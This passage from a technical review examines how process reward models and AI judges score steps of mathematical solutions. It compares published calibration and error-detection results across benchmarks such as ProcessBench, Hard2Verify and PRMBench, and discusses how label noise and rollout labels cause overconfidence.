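| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 60% |

Strong and weak verifiers differ mainly in how many wrong steps they accept. All seven accept most of the correct steps, but they accept between about a fifth and nine tenths of the wrong ones. Accepting every step would give a precision of 58%, and the weakest verifiers barely improve on that. Pandit and colleagues observe that the ranking roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems themselves, and suggest that checking a solution may require some ability to solve the problem. The strongest models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may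 well accept fewer wrong steps.

Scores for finding the first error differ greatly between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama-3.3-70B drops from 58.0 to 2.5.

The wrong steps that verifiers accept on Hard2Verify often look like competent mathematics. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left out one of the cases. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both steps.

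How many errors a verifier accepts also depends on how long it reasons and which model wrote the solution. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased its balanced F1 score on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B was not meaningfully better than one run. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions and least easily in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

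### Measures that use the scores themselves

Other measures avoid the cutoff by using the numerical scores. Suppose n steps have scores pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If the score estimates a success probability, yᵢ is instead the share of correct rollouts. Two of the measures sort the steps into bins of similar scores. Bin b holds n_b steps with average score p̄_b and average outcome ȳ_b, and B is the number of non-empty bins.

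- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|
- Average calibration error = (1/B) · Σ_b |p̄_b − ȳ_b|
- Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Positive Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(pᵢ − yᵢ, 0)²
- AUROC = (W + T/2) / (n₁n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong steps. Of the n₁n₀ pairs of a correct and a wrong step, W are pairs in which the correct step scores higher and T are ties.

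Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use the first four of these, with ten bins of equal width. An invented set of ten steps shows how the measures work:

| Step | Score | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
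| 5 | 0.95 | no | 0.9025 |
| 6 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| 7 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.75 | no | 0.5625 |
| 10 | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 |

The steps fall into three bins. Of the five steps scored 0.95, 80% are correct, a gap of 0.15. Of the four scored 0.75, 75% are correct, so there is no gap. The one step scored 0.25 is wrong, a gap of 0.25. The ECE weights these gaps by the number of steps, which gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.10. The average calibration error weights the bins equally and comes to 0.40/3 ≈ 0.13.

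A bin with only one step can make the average calibration error misleading. Here step 10 supplies a third of the weight, although its score of 0.25 must leave a gap of either 0.25 or 0.75 however good the verifier is. The ECE, by contrast, can hide large errors on a few steps if a PRM scores nearly all the others close to 1. The two measures can also rank verifiers differently. On MathVision, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images, Qiao and colleagues found that DreamPRM had a lower ECE than BetaPRM (0.359 against 0.378) but a higher average calibration error (0.297 against 0.282), though differences this small are within the variation between training runs.

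Both measures also let opposite errors cancel within a bin, as they would for the arithmetic and theorem steps in the earlier example.

The squared errors in the table add up to 1.725 over ten steps, so the Brier score is 0.1725. If a share f of the steps with score s are correct, the average squared error for those steps is (s − f)² + f(1 − f). Only the first term measures calibration. Averaged over the ten steps, the first term is 0.0175 and the second is 0.155, so about nine tenths of this Brier score comes from wrong steps sharing a score with correct ones. As Park and colleagues note, the Brier score usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration, so it may fall because discrimination has improved, with no change in calibration.

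The positive Brier score counts only overestimates. With yes-or-no labels, a correct step can't be overestimated, so the measure is the sum of the squared scores of the wrong steps, divided by the total number of steps: (0.9025 + 0.5625 + 0.0625)/10 ≈ 0.15. Of the five measures, it is the closest to confidence on wrong steps, and it is ambiguous in the same way. The calibrated but useless verifier that gives every step 0.86 has a positive Brier score of 0.14 × 0.86² ≈ 0.10. A verifier that gives every step 0 is just as useless but gets a perfect score of 0.

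The seven correct and three wrong steps form 21 pairs. The correct step scores higher in 11 of them and ties in 7, which gives an AUROC of (11 + 3.5)/21 ≈ 0.69. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values, and when it is calculated over many problems it can also hide an inability to compare steps within one solution. A verifier that only recognizes easy problems will give higher scores to their steps, most of which are correct, and so reach an AUROC well above 0.5 without being any help in finding the wrong step in a given proof.

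### Cutoffs chosen on the benchmark

In the ten-step example, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts two of the three wrong steps. A cutoff of 0.8 accepts only one, but also rejects three correct steps. The acceptance rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the cutoff, and researchers often choose the cutoff using the benchmark itself.

For the Skywork PRMs, Zheng and colleagues used the cutoff that gave the highest F1 score on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The GSM8K results are somewhat inflated because the cutoff was tuned and tested on the same solutions. They applied the same cutoff to the olympiad problems, and its being fitted to grade-school arithmetic may explain part of the PRMs' sharp drop in performance there. Pandit and colleagues used the same method to set cutoffs for the PRMs on Hard2Verify.

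Tuning the cutoff is reasonable for measuring how well a PRM could find errors. But it makes the acceptance rate poor evidence of overconfidence, because the tuned cutoff could be 0.3 or 0.8, and a wrong step can pass a cutoff of 0.3 without a high score.

Song and colleagues report two very different PRMScores for Skywork's 7B model, 65.1 in their main comparison and 36.2 in their analysis of bias. In the bias analysis, the model looks extremely strict, accepting only 30.1% of correct steps and rejecting 79.7% of wrong ones. A different cutoff could produce such a gap between the scores. A reader who saw only the second result would conclude that this PRM hardly ever overrates a step.

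### Planted and natural errors

Pandit and colleagues object to PRMBench because errors planted by a language model may not resemble the ones models make when solving problems. A planted error may be easier to spot because it clashes with the steps around it, or harder because the rest of the solution is sound. Song and colleagues also drew PRMBench's original solutions from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have learned from an unaltered copy of a solution that its steps are correct.

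How often the smaller Qwen PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepts wrong steps seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, it finds the first error in 71% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 55% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, according to Agrawal and colleagues' figures (which appear to count errors as the positive class). If the PRM accepts the first wrong step, it has failed to locate it, so it accepts at most 29% and 45% of first errors on these subsets. On PRMBench, it accepts 69% of wrong steps.

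The planted errors may not explain this difference, because Hard2Verify's errors are natural too, and the calculation used for the table above gives an acceptance rate of about 72% there. Difficulty is one possible reason. Another is that PRMBench and Hard2Verify, unlike ProcessBench, test steps after the first error, and the Qwen team removed such steps from its training data. Under Hard2Verify's strict marking, a later step can count as wrong even if it follows validly from an earlier mistake, and a PRM that scores each inference by itself will tend to accept it. PRMBench also includes redundant steps that contain no mistake. The published comparisons don't separate these influences, so there is no single figure for how often this PRM accepts wrong steps.

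### Correct steps labelled wrong

Labeling errors raise the apparent rate of confident mistakes, and even a few can matter. Suppose that 860 of 1,000 steps are correct and that annotators mark 2% of those as wrong. About 17 correct steps are then counted with the 140 wrong ones and make up 11% of the steps labeled wrong. A flawless verifier would accept those 17, so it would appear to accept 11% of wrong steps. The effect on a poor verifier is much smaller. One with ReasonEval-7B's acceptance rates would appear to accept 81% of wrong steps instead of 79%.

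The distortion is worst among the highest scores, because a good verifier tends to give high scores to correct steps that were mislabelled as wrong. Suppose that half of all correct steps, but only a tenth of wrong ones, score above 0.95. That range then contains 14 real errors and about 9 mislabelled steps, so nearly four in ten of the apparent confident errors are labelling mistakes. Measured accuracy in that range would be 95% instead of the true 97%, enough to make a calibrated verifier look slightly overconfident. This calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's scores. If annotators tend to mislabel the same steps that the verifier gives low scores, fewer of the mislabelled steps will score highly.

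Lightman and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They used automatic grading to find solutions with wrong answers, but the grader sometimes marked a correct one as wrong. When they selected the solutions their PRM rated highest, they would have included these misgraded solutions too. Such errors account for some of the 13.2% of solutions in the main phase that ended correctly, and the researchers deliberately added the rest. Their labellers read every step, so they could correct the grader.

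Labelling steps is hard even for experts. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of those with errors, compared with 80.1% of those without. Zheng and colleagues accept that some labels may still be wrong, especially on olympiad problems. Discarding the solutions on which annotators couldn't agree probably reduced the number of bad labels, but it may also have removed some of the subtlest errors, which verifiers would be most likely to miss.

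Labeling correct steps as wrong does more harm when a benchmark has a larger share of correct steps. On Hard2Verify, where 58% of steps are correct, if 2% of those were marked wrong, they would make up about 3% of the "wrong" set, compared with 11% in the example above. When most steps are correct, a second expert can check the supposedly wrong steps that score highest, which in the example means rereading only 23 of the 1,000 steps.

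## Do the scores match actual correctness when tested directly?

Researchers have compared the Qwen PRM's scores with both of the quantities they might estimate. The scores are much too high as estimates of a generator's chance of reaching the right answer, especially on hard problems. They closely match expert labels of whether each step is correct, but what appears to be the only published test of this first adjusted the scores using labelled solutions. The results differ partly because of the PRM and partly because of how the tests work.

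### Scores against success rates

Park and colleagues had six small open models write eight solutions to each problem in MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and to each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder American competition. They cut each solution off after every step and had the model that wrote it continue from there eight times. They then compared the share of correct continuations with the PRM's score for the same partial solution.

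The table lists the generators by how often they solve a MATH500 problem in a single attempt. The two whose names begin with R1 were trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Generator | MATH500 solved | ECE on MATH500 | AIME solved | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
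| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |

Most of the error comes from overestimation. The positive Brier score, which counts only scores that are too high, makes up 71% to 92% of the full Brier score on MATH500 and 97% to 99% on AIME.

Park and colleagues also plot each prefix's error, the score minus the share of correct continuations. The histograms skew positive, and some have a separate peak near +1, most visibly for weak generators and AIME problems. Prefixes in this peak scored close to 1, but almost none of their continuations succeeded. The harmless opening remark about tan 100° + 4 sin 100° would fall in this peak if a PRM rated it correct, because the generator almost never solves that problem.

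Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success probability, with a standard deviation of 0.18 when the true value is 0.5. This noise widens the histograms and raises the Brier score by as much as 0.03, but it pushes estimates up as often as down, so it can't explain why the errors are mostly positive.

Park and colleagues conclude that the PRM overestimates weak generators most. This holds on MATH500, where the ECE falls almost steadily as the generators improve. On AIME the order is nearly reversed, and the PRM overestimates R1-Qwen-7B, the best of the six generators, the most. Since nearly all the AIME errors are overestimates, adding the ECE to the success rate gives a rough average score, about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM therefore scores R1-Qwen-7B's work higher, and the gap is larger than the difference in success rates. One would expect this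 if R1-Qwen-7B writes many valid steps on problems that it still fails to finish.

The PRM's scores for problems with no solution attached are even harder to defend as success probabilities. Park and colleagues used them to decide how many solutions to sample. If each solution is correct with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one correct solution requires log(0.01)/log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, so one sample is enough only if p is at least 0.99. With the unadjusted scores, this rule gave an average of 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. At least 96% of the MATH500 problems and 75% of the AIME problems must therefore have scored 0.99 or more, yet Llama-3.2-1B solves an AIME problem only about once in 240 attempts.

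These scores are the same for all six generators because the PRM receives only the problem. The generators' average success rates on MATH500 range from 0.23 to 0.80, so any average score the PRM gives the bare problems will be off by at least 0.29 for either the weakest generator or the strongest. Park and colleagues also note that success depends on the generator and on how one samples from it, and that a PRM receives neither as input.

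### A second measurement with higher errors

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, measured the Qwen PRM's calibration again on data that Park and colleagues had released. They found much higher ECEs, 0.17 to 0.44 on MATH problems and 0.56 to 0.77 on AIME. Greenewald is an author of both papers.

Some of the difference clearly arises because Ma and colleagues used 500 problems from MATH's training portion instead of MATH500 and sorted scores into 12 bins of their own design. Neither change can explain the gap on AIME, because the problems come from the same two years of the competition and the Brier score, which uses no bins, also more than doubles for Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.19 to 0.45. That gap may come from which prefixes each team counted and how it weighted them, but the published descriptions don't settle this. On MATH500, the earlier paper's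 figures for ECE and average calibration error agree to four decimal places for all six generators, although the two measures weight bins differently and diverge on AIME. This suggests a slip or a change of method.

The exact size of the error is therefore uncertain, but much of the pattern is the same in both papers. The PRM mostly overestimates success, and does so more on AIME. The error on MATH problems is largest for Llama-3.2-1B and smallest for Qwen-2.5-7B, and the error on AIME is largest for R1-Qwen-7B.

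Ma and colleagues also report results for ReasonEval-7B and Math-Shepherd-7B, the two PRMs that scored the cosine problem at the start. The ranges cover the same six generators.

| PRM | ECE on MATH problems | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 0.17–0.44 | 0.56–0.77 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.10–0.48 | 0.58–0.77 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.03–0.34 | 0.22–0.53 |

Math-Shepherd-7B has the lowest error of the three for every generator on both sets of problems. It is also the one that learned from rollout labels, and so from estimates of success. Its errors don't all point the same way, either. For the two R1 generators on MATH problems, more than 60% of its squared error comes from scores that are too low. (The papers disagree about ReasonEval-7B, which Park and colleagues describe as fairly well calibrated before any adjustment.)

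### Scores against step labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared scores with step correctness on 16,548 expert-labelled steps from ProcessBench. They tested the Qwen PRM and two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both judges assessed whether each step was correct. One judge's score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens for the two possible answers. The other was the judge described earlier, which they call a decision model and which has a separately trained output layer that gives a probability for each option. The decision model was not trained on step labels.

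| Verifier | Labelled solutions used for adjustment | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, token probabilities | none | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Judge, token probabilities | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen PRM | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Decision model | none | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

The adjusted Qwen PRM has an ECE of 0.012, so its scores differ from the observed frequencies by about one percentage point on average. The table has no row for the unadjusted PRM, and nobody else seems to have published its ECE against step labels. The original ECE can't be inferred from 0.012, because verifiers with very different initial errors have almost the same ECE after adjustment. Adjustment lowered the ECE from 0.211 to 0.015 for the judge read through its token probabilities, and from 0.073 to 0.011 for the decision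 model. Even a constant score could reach an ECE this low, so Agnihotri and Kapoor rely on the Brier score for comparisons.

The 100 labels are also more data than the number suggests, because each is a whole labelled solution. At the benchmark's average of 4.9 labelled steps per solution, they cover nearly 500 steps. They come from the same benchmark as the test steps, with the same mixture of easy and hard problems. An ECE pooled over that mixture would also not reveal scores that are too low on grade-school problems and too high on olympiad ones.

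Most steps in this test are correct, which limits how much of the judge's unadjusted ECE of 0.211 can come from confident scores on wrong steps. Half of the 3,400 solutions have wrong final answers, and Zhang and colleagues count another 521 with right answers but faulty reasoning, so 2,221 solutions contain an error. If the 16,548 steps run up to and including the first error in each solution, as their number suggests, about 13% of them are wrong. A score can exceed the outcome by at most 1 on a wrong step and can't exceed it on a correct one, so overestimation can contribute at most 0.13 to the ECE. At least 0.08 must therefore come from scores that are too low. The judge's Brier score of 0.122 was also slightly worse than the 0.116 that a constant score of 0.87 would get, although it ranked the steps well.

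A similar calculation limits how overconfident the unadjusted Qwen PRM could have been in this test. According to Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results, it located about 1,340 of the 2,221 first errors. Its scores on wrong steps would be highest if it gave the other 881 errors a score of 1 and the ones it located a score just under a cutoff of 0.5. Those scores would total about 1,550. Dividing that total by 16,548 shows that overestimation could add at most about 0.09 to ECE. The PRM may also have scored correct steps too low, and the published results don't limit that error.

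*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* treats every step after the first error as wrong. This ceiling would be higher under that convention, and the same PRM could be found considerably more overconfident on the same solutions.

### Overconfidence, or the answer to another question?

The Qwen PRM can look poor against success rates and good against step labels without contradiction. The ProcessBench test allowed an adjustment using labels, and about 87% of the steps in its material are correct, so average overestimation there can't exceed about 0.13. On AIME, where the generators succeed in 0.4% to 14% of attempts, it can reach 0.86 or more. Success rates also depend on the generator's ability to finish the solution, which doesn't matter for judging a step that is already written.

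The PRM's developers considered success probability as a training target and rejected it. They first labeled a step correct if any of eight rollouts from it succeeded. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then checked every step, and the team discarded solutions where the two methods disagreed about the location of the error. They also tried using the share of successful continuations as the label, but this worked clearly worse on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues argue that the correctness of a step should be deterministic, and that giving fully correct steps labels below 1 makes it harder for the PRM to tell them from wrong ones.

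A comparison with Math-Shepherd-7B supports this reading. Its scores are closer to success rates than the Qwen PRM's in all of Ma and colleagues' tests. But among the 259 Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer through a faulty step, it finds the error in only 15%, while the Qwen PRM finds it in 56%. Each PRM does better on the quantity that its labels mainly reflect. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two PRMs also differ in their base models and training data. A PRM that generally gives lower scores will also overestimate less, whatever it was trained to predict. But Qiao and colleagues saw a related effect in a PRM that they trained on success rates for problems with images. On familiar problems, its errors centred on zero for the generator used to produce its labels, but were mostly positive for a weaker generator.

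The difference between the two targets can be large enough to produce errors like those on AIME. Take the solutions to olympiad problems that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for Hard2Verify, where experts judged more than half of the steps correct but only 4 of the 72 solutions. A flawless verifier of step correctness would give these steps an average score above 0.5, although only about 6% of the solutions succeeded. Someone who read its scores as success probabilities would find them too high by roughly 0.45, which is more than the Qwen PRM's ECE on AIME for four of Park and colleagues' six generators. (Success is stricter in this example, since it requires the whole solution to be correct and not just the answer.)

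On MATH500, the choice of target could account for all of the error with the stronger generators. Under the "any of eight" rule, a prefix from which Qwen-2.5-7B succeeds 80% of the time should score close to 1, which overestimates the success rate by about 0.2. The measured ECE for this generator is smaller, at 0.10.

AIME is harder to interpret. If the scores are calibrated for step correctness, their average must equal the share of steps that are valid. By Park and colleagues' figures, that share would be about 24% for Llama-3.2-1B and 65% for R1-Qwen-7B, which is believable. By Ma and colleagues' figures, it would be about 58% and 91%. It is hard to believe that a model with one billion parameters gets most of its steps right on problems it almost never solves, so their measurements would imply real overconfidence about step correctness as well. The conclusion for AIME therefore depends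 heavily on an unexplained disagreement between the two papers, and nobody appears to have labelled the steps in question.

Hard2Verify gives a separate reason to suspect overconfidence on hard problems. Only about 61% of the steps that the larger Qwen PRM accepts on that benchmark are correct, so it is calibrated there only if the scores of those steps average about 0.61. An average that low seems unlikely because the smaller PRM gives bare problems scores of 0.99, although that evidence comes from a different input and model size. A large part of the error against success rates probably comes from reading the scores as success probabilities, which they were not designed to be, but the PRMs are probably also somewhat overconfident about the steps themselves on competition problems.

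Complete solutions would offer a cleaner test. If every step of a finished solution is correct, its answer is correct too, so the two targets nearly coincide. Among 1,000 finished solutions whose step scores multiply to 0.9, about 900 should contain no error if the scores are calibrated. Those 900 would have the right answer, and some of the others may reach it by luck. Clearly fewer than 900 right answers would be evidence of overconfidence about the steps, and checking for this requires only the answer key.

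### High scores for whole answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor examined the highest scores for whole answers, and part of their result appeared earlier as an example of overconfidence. They used 1,024 answers in each of five domains, written by four older models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The decision model estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and they did not adjust its scores.

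| Domain (benchmark) | Answers that are correct | Answers scored above 0.9 | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 36% | 128 | 87% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 224 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 50% | 197 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 49 | 76% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 60% | 487 | 74% |

The result for mathematics is slightly below the 90% that calibration requires, but with 128 answers the difference could easily be chance. On GPQA, about 37 of the 49 answers were correct, when more than 44 should have been. That is over three standard deviations too few, even with such a small sample. In programming, about 360 of the 487 answers were correct, when at least 438 should have been.

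The decision model scored nearly half of the programming answers above 0.9, compared with an eighth of the mathematics answers, so it gave high scores most often in the domain where they were least reliable. On GPQA it rarely gave such scores, so their unreliability hardly affects the overall ECE. That figure is 0.118, close to the 0.096 for MMLU-Pro, although accuracy among answers scored above 0.9 is 18 percentage points lower on GPQA. Someone who intends to trust only the highest scores therefore needs to check their accuracy separately. No such check seems to exist for the steps that a PRM scores above 0.9.

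Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected responses, had a far larger error. Agnihotri and Kapoor used it to score the answers from all five domains, then converted the rewards to values between 0 and 1 with the function σ from the pairwise loss. The average value was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

Those values are not estimates of correctness. Training on preferences usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is σ(r_A − r_B). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses rewards of 3.2 and 1.7 as an example. With these rewards, the model predicts that people will prefer the first response with probability σ(1.5), or 82%. Subtracting 5 from both rewards leaves this prediction unchanged but lowers σ(r) for the first response from 0.96 to 0.14. The training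 data fit both pairs of rewards equally well. They also don't indicate whether the preferred response was correct, since people can prefer the better of two wrong answers.

The version of the Qwen PRM that Agrawal and colleagues retrained on pairs of steps has a lower false-positive rate, but that isn't evidence that 90% of the steps it scores 0.9 are correct.

Skywork-Reward-V2 does much better at the task it learned, which is picking the better of two responses. On RM-Bench, which tests this, its Brier score was 0.079 after an adjustment with 100 labels, about half the decision model's 0.160. On the individual answers from the five domains, the decision model did better, scoring 0.184 to Skywork-Reward-V2's 0.217.

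## Why do verifiers give wrong steps high scores?

Agrawal and colleagues trace high scores on wrong steps to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. Other researchers blame labels that mark wrong steps as correct, labels made with a stronger generator, or verifiers whose scores depend on how a step is written. The cause matters because adjusting the scores can fix miscalibration, but it can't make a verifier detect errors that it can't distinguish from valid steps.

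### Too few wrong steps in the training data

In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions end in the correct answer. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on such data with cross-entropy inherits the imbalance and scores wrong steps too high. The low share of correct solutions matters little here, since a PRM learns from the steps. That share is low because the labellers mostly received solutions with wrong answers, while correct steps are common because labelling stopped at the first error.

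The share of correct steps in PRM800K is probably higher than the 73.1% labelled positive, and is about nine in ten if neutral steps count as correct. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. About 95% of the labels come from the main phase, where each solution could receive at most one negative label, so at most about a tenth of those labels are negative. Most of the 27% of labels that aren't positive must therefore be neutral. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict positive, neutral and negative as three separate labels, and counted neutral steps as positive only later, when scoring solutions.

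Even so, imbalance alone doesn't make a PRM miscalibrated. As shown earlier, cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the share of such steps that are labelled correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a step is correct are

odds = π/(1 − π) × L,

where π is the share of correct steps in the training data and L is how common steps like this one are among correct steps, divided by how common they are among wrong ones. Suppose a step looks suspicious, with L = 1/3. If half the training steps are correct, its score should be 0.25. If 90% are correct, the odds are 9 × 1/3 = 3, so its score should be 0.75. The second PRM is more lenient, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it accepts the step. But three quarters of such steps in its training data are correct, so the score is calibrated there. Changing π multiplies every step's odds by the same factor, which leaves the order of the scores, and therefore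 discrimination, unchanged.

Cross-entropy isn't lenient on wrong steps either. Agrawal and colleagues note that it treats a score of 0.80 on a wrong step as a large error and pushes the score hard towards 0, even when the correct alternative already scores higher. They object that this may suppress sound reasoning that the two steps share, which would make a PRM too strict.

The imbalance can cause overconfidence only if something else also goes wrong, such as a change in the material being scored. On Hard2Verify, where 58% of steps are correct, the suspicious step above would deserve a score of about 0.32, but the lenient PRM would still give it 0.75.

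Another possible reason is that the PRM sees too few subtle errors in training to learn to recognize them. It would then score them much like the correct steps they resemble. This is a failure of discrimination, and the PRM's average score could still be right. If the output layer has a bias term, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is the sum of (p − y) over the training steps, where p is the score and y is the label. This sum is zero at the minimum, so the average score equals the share of positive labels. The equality holds only for the training data as a whole, so scores can still be too high for theorem steps and too low for arithmetic steps.

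Agrawal and colleagues ran an experiment that partly tests their explanation. They fine-tuned the Qwen PRM on matched pairs of a correct and a wrong step, once with cross-entropy and once with their pairwise loss. The data were balanced in both cases. If imbalance had caused the leniency, balanced training with cross-entropy should have reduced it noticeably, but the false-positive rate on PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. The pairwise loss lowered it to 61.8%. A separate run with cross-entropy on 132,000 pairs still left the rate at 67.0%. (Many of the "wrong" steps in that larger set were later steps of the same solution that came too early, which may teach a PRM little about false statements.)

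This result is evidence against imbalance as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because a short round of fine-tuning may not undo what a PRM learned from a much larger dataset. The Qwen PRM also doesn't fit the argument well, since Zhang and colleagues trained it on filtered rollout labels rather than PRM800K. Their data was probably imbalanced too, because they removed every step after the first one labelled wrong.

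The PRM trained on PRM800K was far from the most lenient of the four in the table, all built on the same base model. An error counts as found only if the PRM identifies the first wrong step in a ProcessBench solution.

| Source of labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: error-free solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: error-free solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
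| Judge model | 44% | 99% | 22% | 95% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 62% | 91% | 12% | 54% |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 46% | 96% | 4% | 95% |

On the harder problems, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels accepted nearly every error-free solution but found only 4% of the errors. The one trained on the Qwen team's rollouts also found few errors, and it flagged a step in almost half of the error-free solutions. Changing its cutoff would reduce one of these failures only by increasing the other, so it must be poor at telling wrong steps from correct ones. The judge-labelled PRM was trained on the same 860,000 solutions and did better on both counts, which suggests that the rollout labels were the cause of the weakness.

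### When rollouts label a wrong step correct

A generator can reach the right answer after a wrong step by correcting the mistake or by making a second mistake that cancels the first. It can also fail after a good step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often such cases affect rollout labels by comparing those labels with human ones on part of PRM800K's test set. They used seven Qwen generators, with eight rollouts per step, and labelled a step correct if any rollout reached the right answer.

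The two kinds of label agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger generators did not improve agreement, which was 63% for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters and 66% for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. A more capable generator can finish more of the correct solutions, but it can presumably also reach the right answer from more of the wrong ones.

To isolate repairs, Xie and colleagues had a judge model check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. They counted rollouts with such a correction as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the human labels rose to 67–69%. Explicit repairs therefore account for only a small part of the disagreement. The rest must include good steps after which the generator failed and wrong steps after which it succeeded without an explicit correction.

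Removing the repairs nevertheless greatly improved a PRM trained on the labels. The share of first errors it found rose from 33% to 56% on GSM8K and from 13% to 21% on Omni-MATH. It also accepted slightly more of the error-free solutions on both. A PRM that had only become stricter would have accepted fewer, so the false labels had been making it worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

In one of their examples, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly divides by 3 and then by 7 to get 481, but treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on the original rollout labels gave this step a score of 0.889 and gave the next step, which names 481 as the largest prime factor, 0.867. The PRM trained on labels with the repairs removed gave the two steps 0.426 and 0.493.

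The first PRM may have been well calibrated to its labels. Under the "any of eight" rule, a score of 0.889 is right if the generator recovers from the wrong step in about 24% of its attempts, since 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁸ ≈ 0.89. But the score is far too high as an estimate of whether the step is correct, because the step is false.

The shares of wrong and correct steps that rollouts mislabel depend on the problem, so even a perfectly trained PRM can score a wrong step above a correct one. Suppose a generator repairs a wrong step on an easy problem in 40% of its attempts, and succeeds from a correct step on a hard problem in 5%. Under the eight-rollout rule, the ideal scores are 0.98 for the wrong step and 0.34 for the correct one. If both error rates were constant across problems, the PRM's scores would cover a narrower range but still rank steps properly. Rollout labels can therefore damage both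 calibration and discrimination when the aim is to judge step correctness, and the damage to discrimination is likely to be worst when comparing steps from different problems.

The generator's failures on hard problems seem to cause much of the harm. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successful rollouts for a step to count as correct. This should remove some of the repaired errors, but it also marks more good steps as wrong. As the requirement rose, the trained PRMs got worse both at finding errors and at choosing among complete solutions. The high rate of false alarms on Omni-MATH in the table above fits this explanation. On GSM8K, where the generator usually succeeds, the same PRM found more errors than the ones trained on human or judge labels.

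Rollout labels can also make a PRM look worse than it is. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes almost no separation between the scores a rollout-trained PRM gave to correct and wrong steps. The distance between the two distributions was 0.092, so their averages can't differ by more than that. For a PRM trained on the paper's own labels, the distance was 0.135. Yet the two PRMs ordered the steps almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.759 and 0.765.

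### What agreement between two labellers removes

Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise with the filter described earlier, which keeps a solution only if rollouts and a judge model agree on where any first error occurs. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. For the rest, at least one method must have been wrong about where the first error was.

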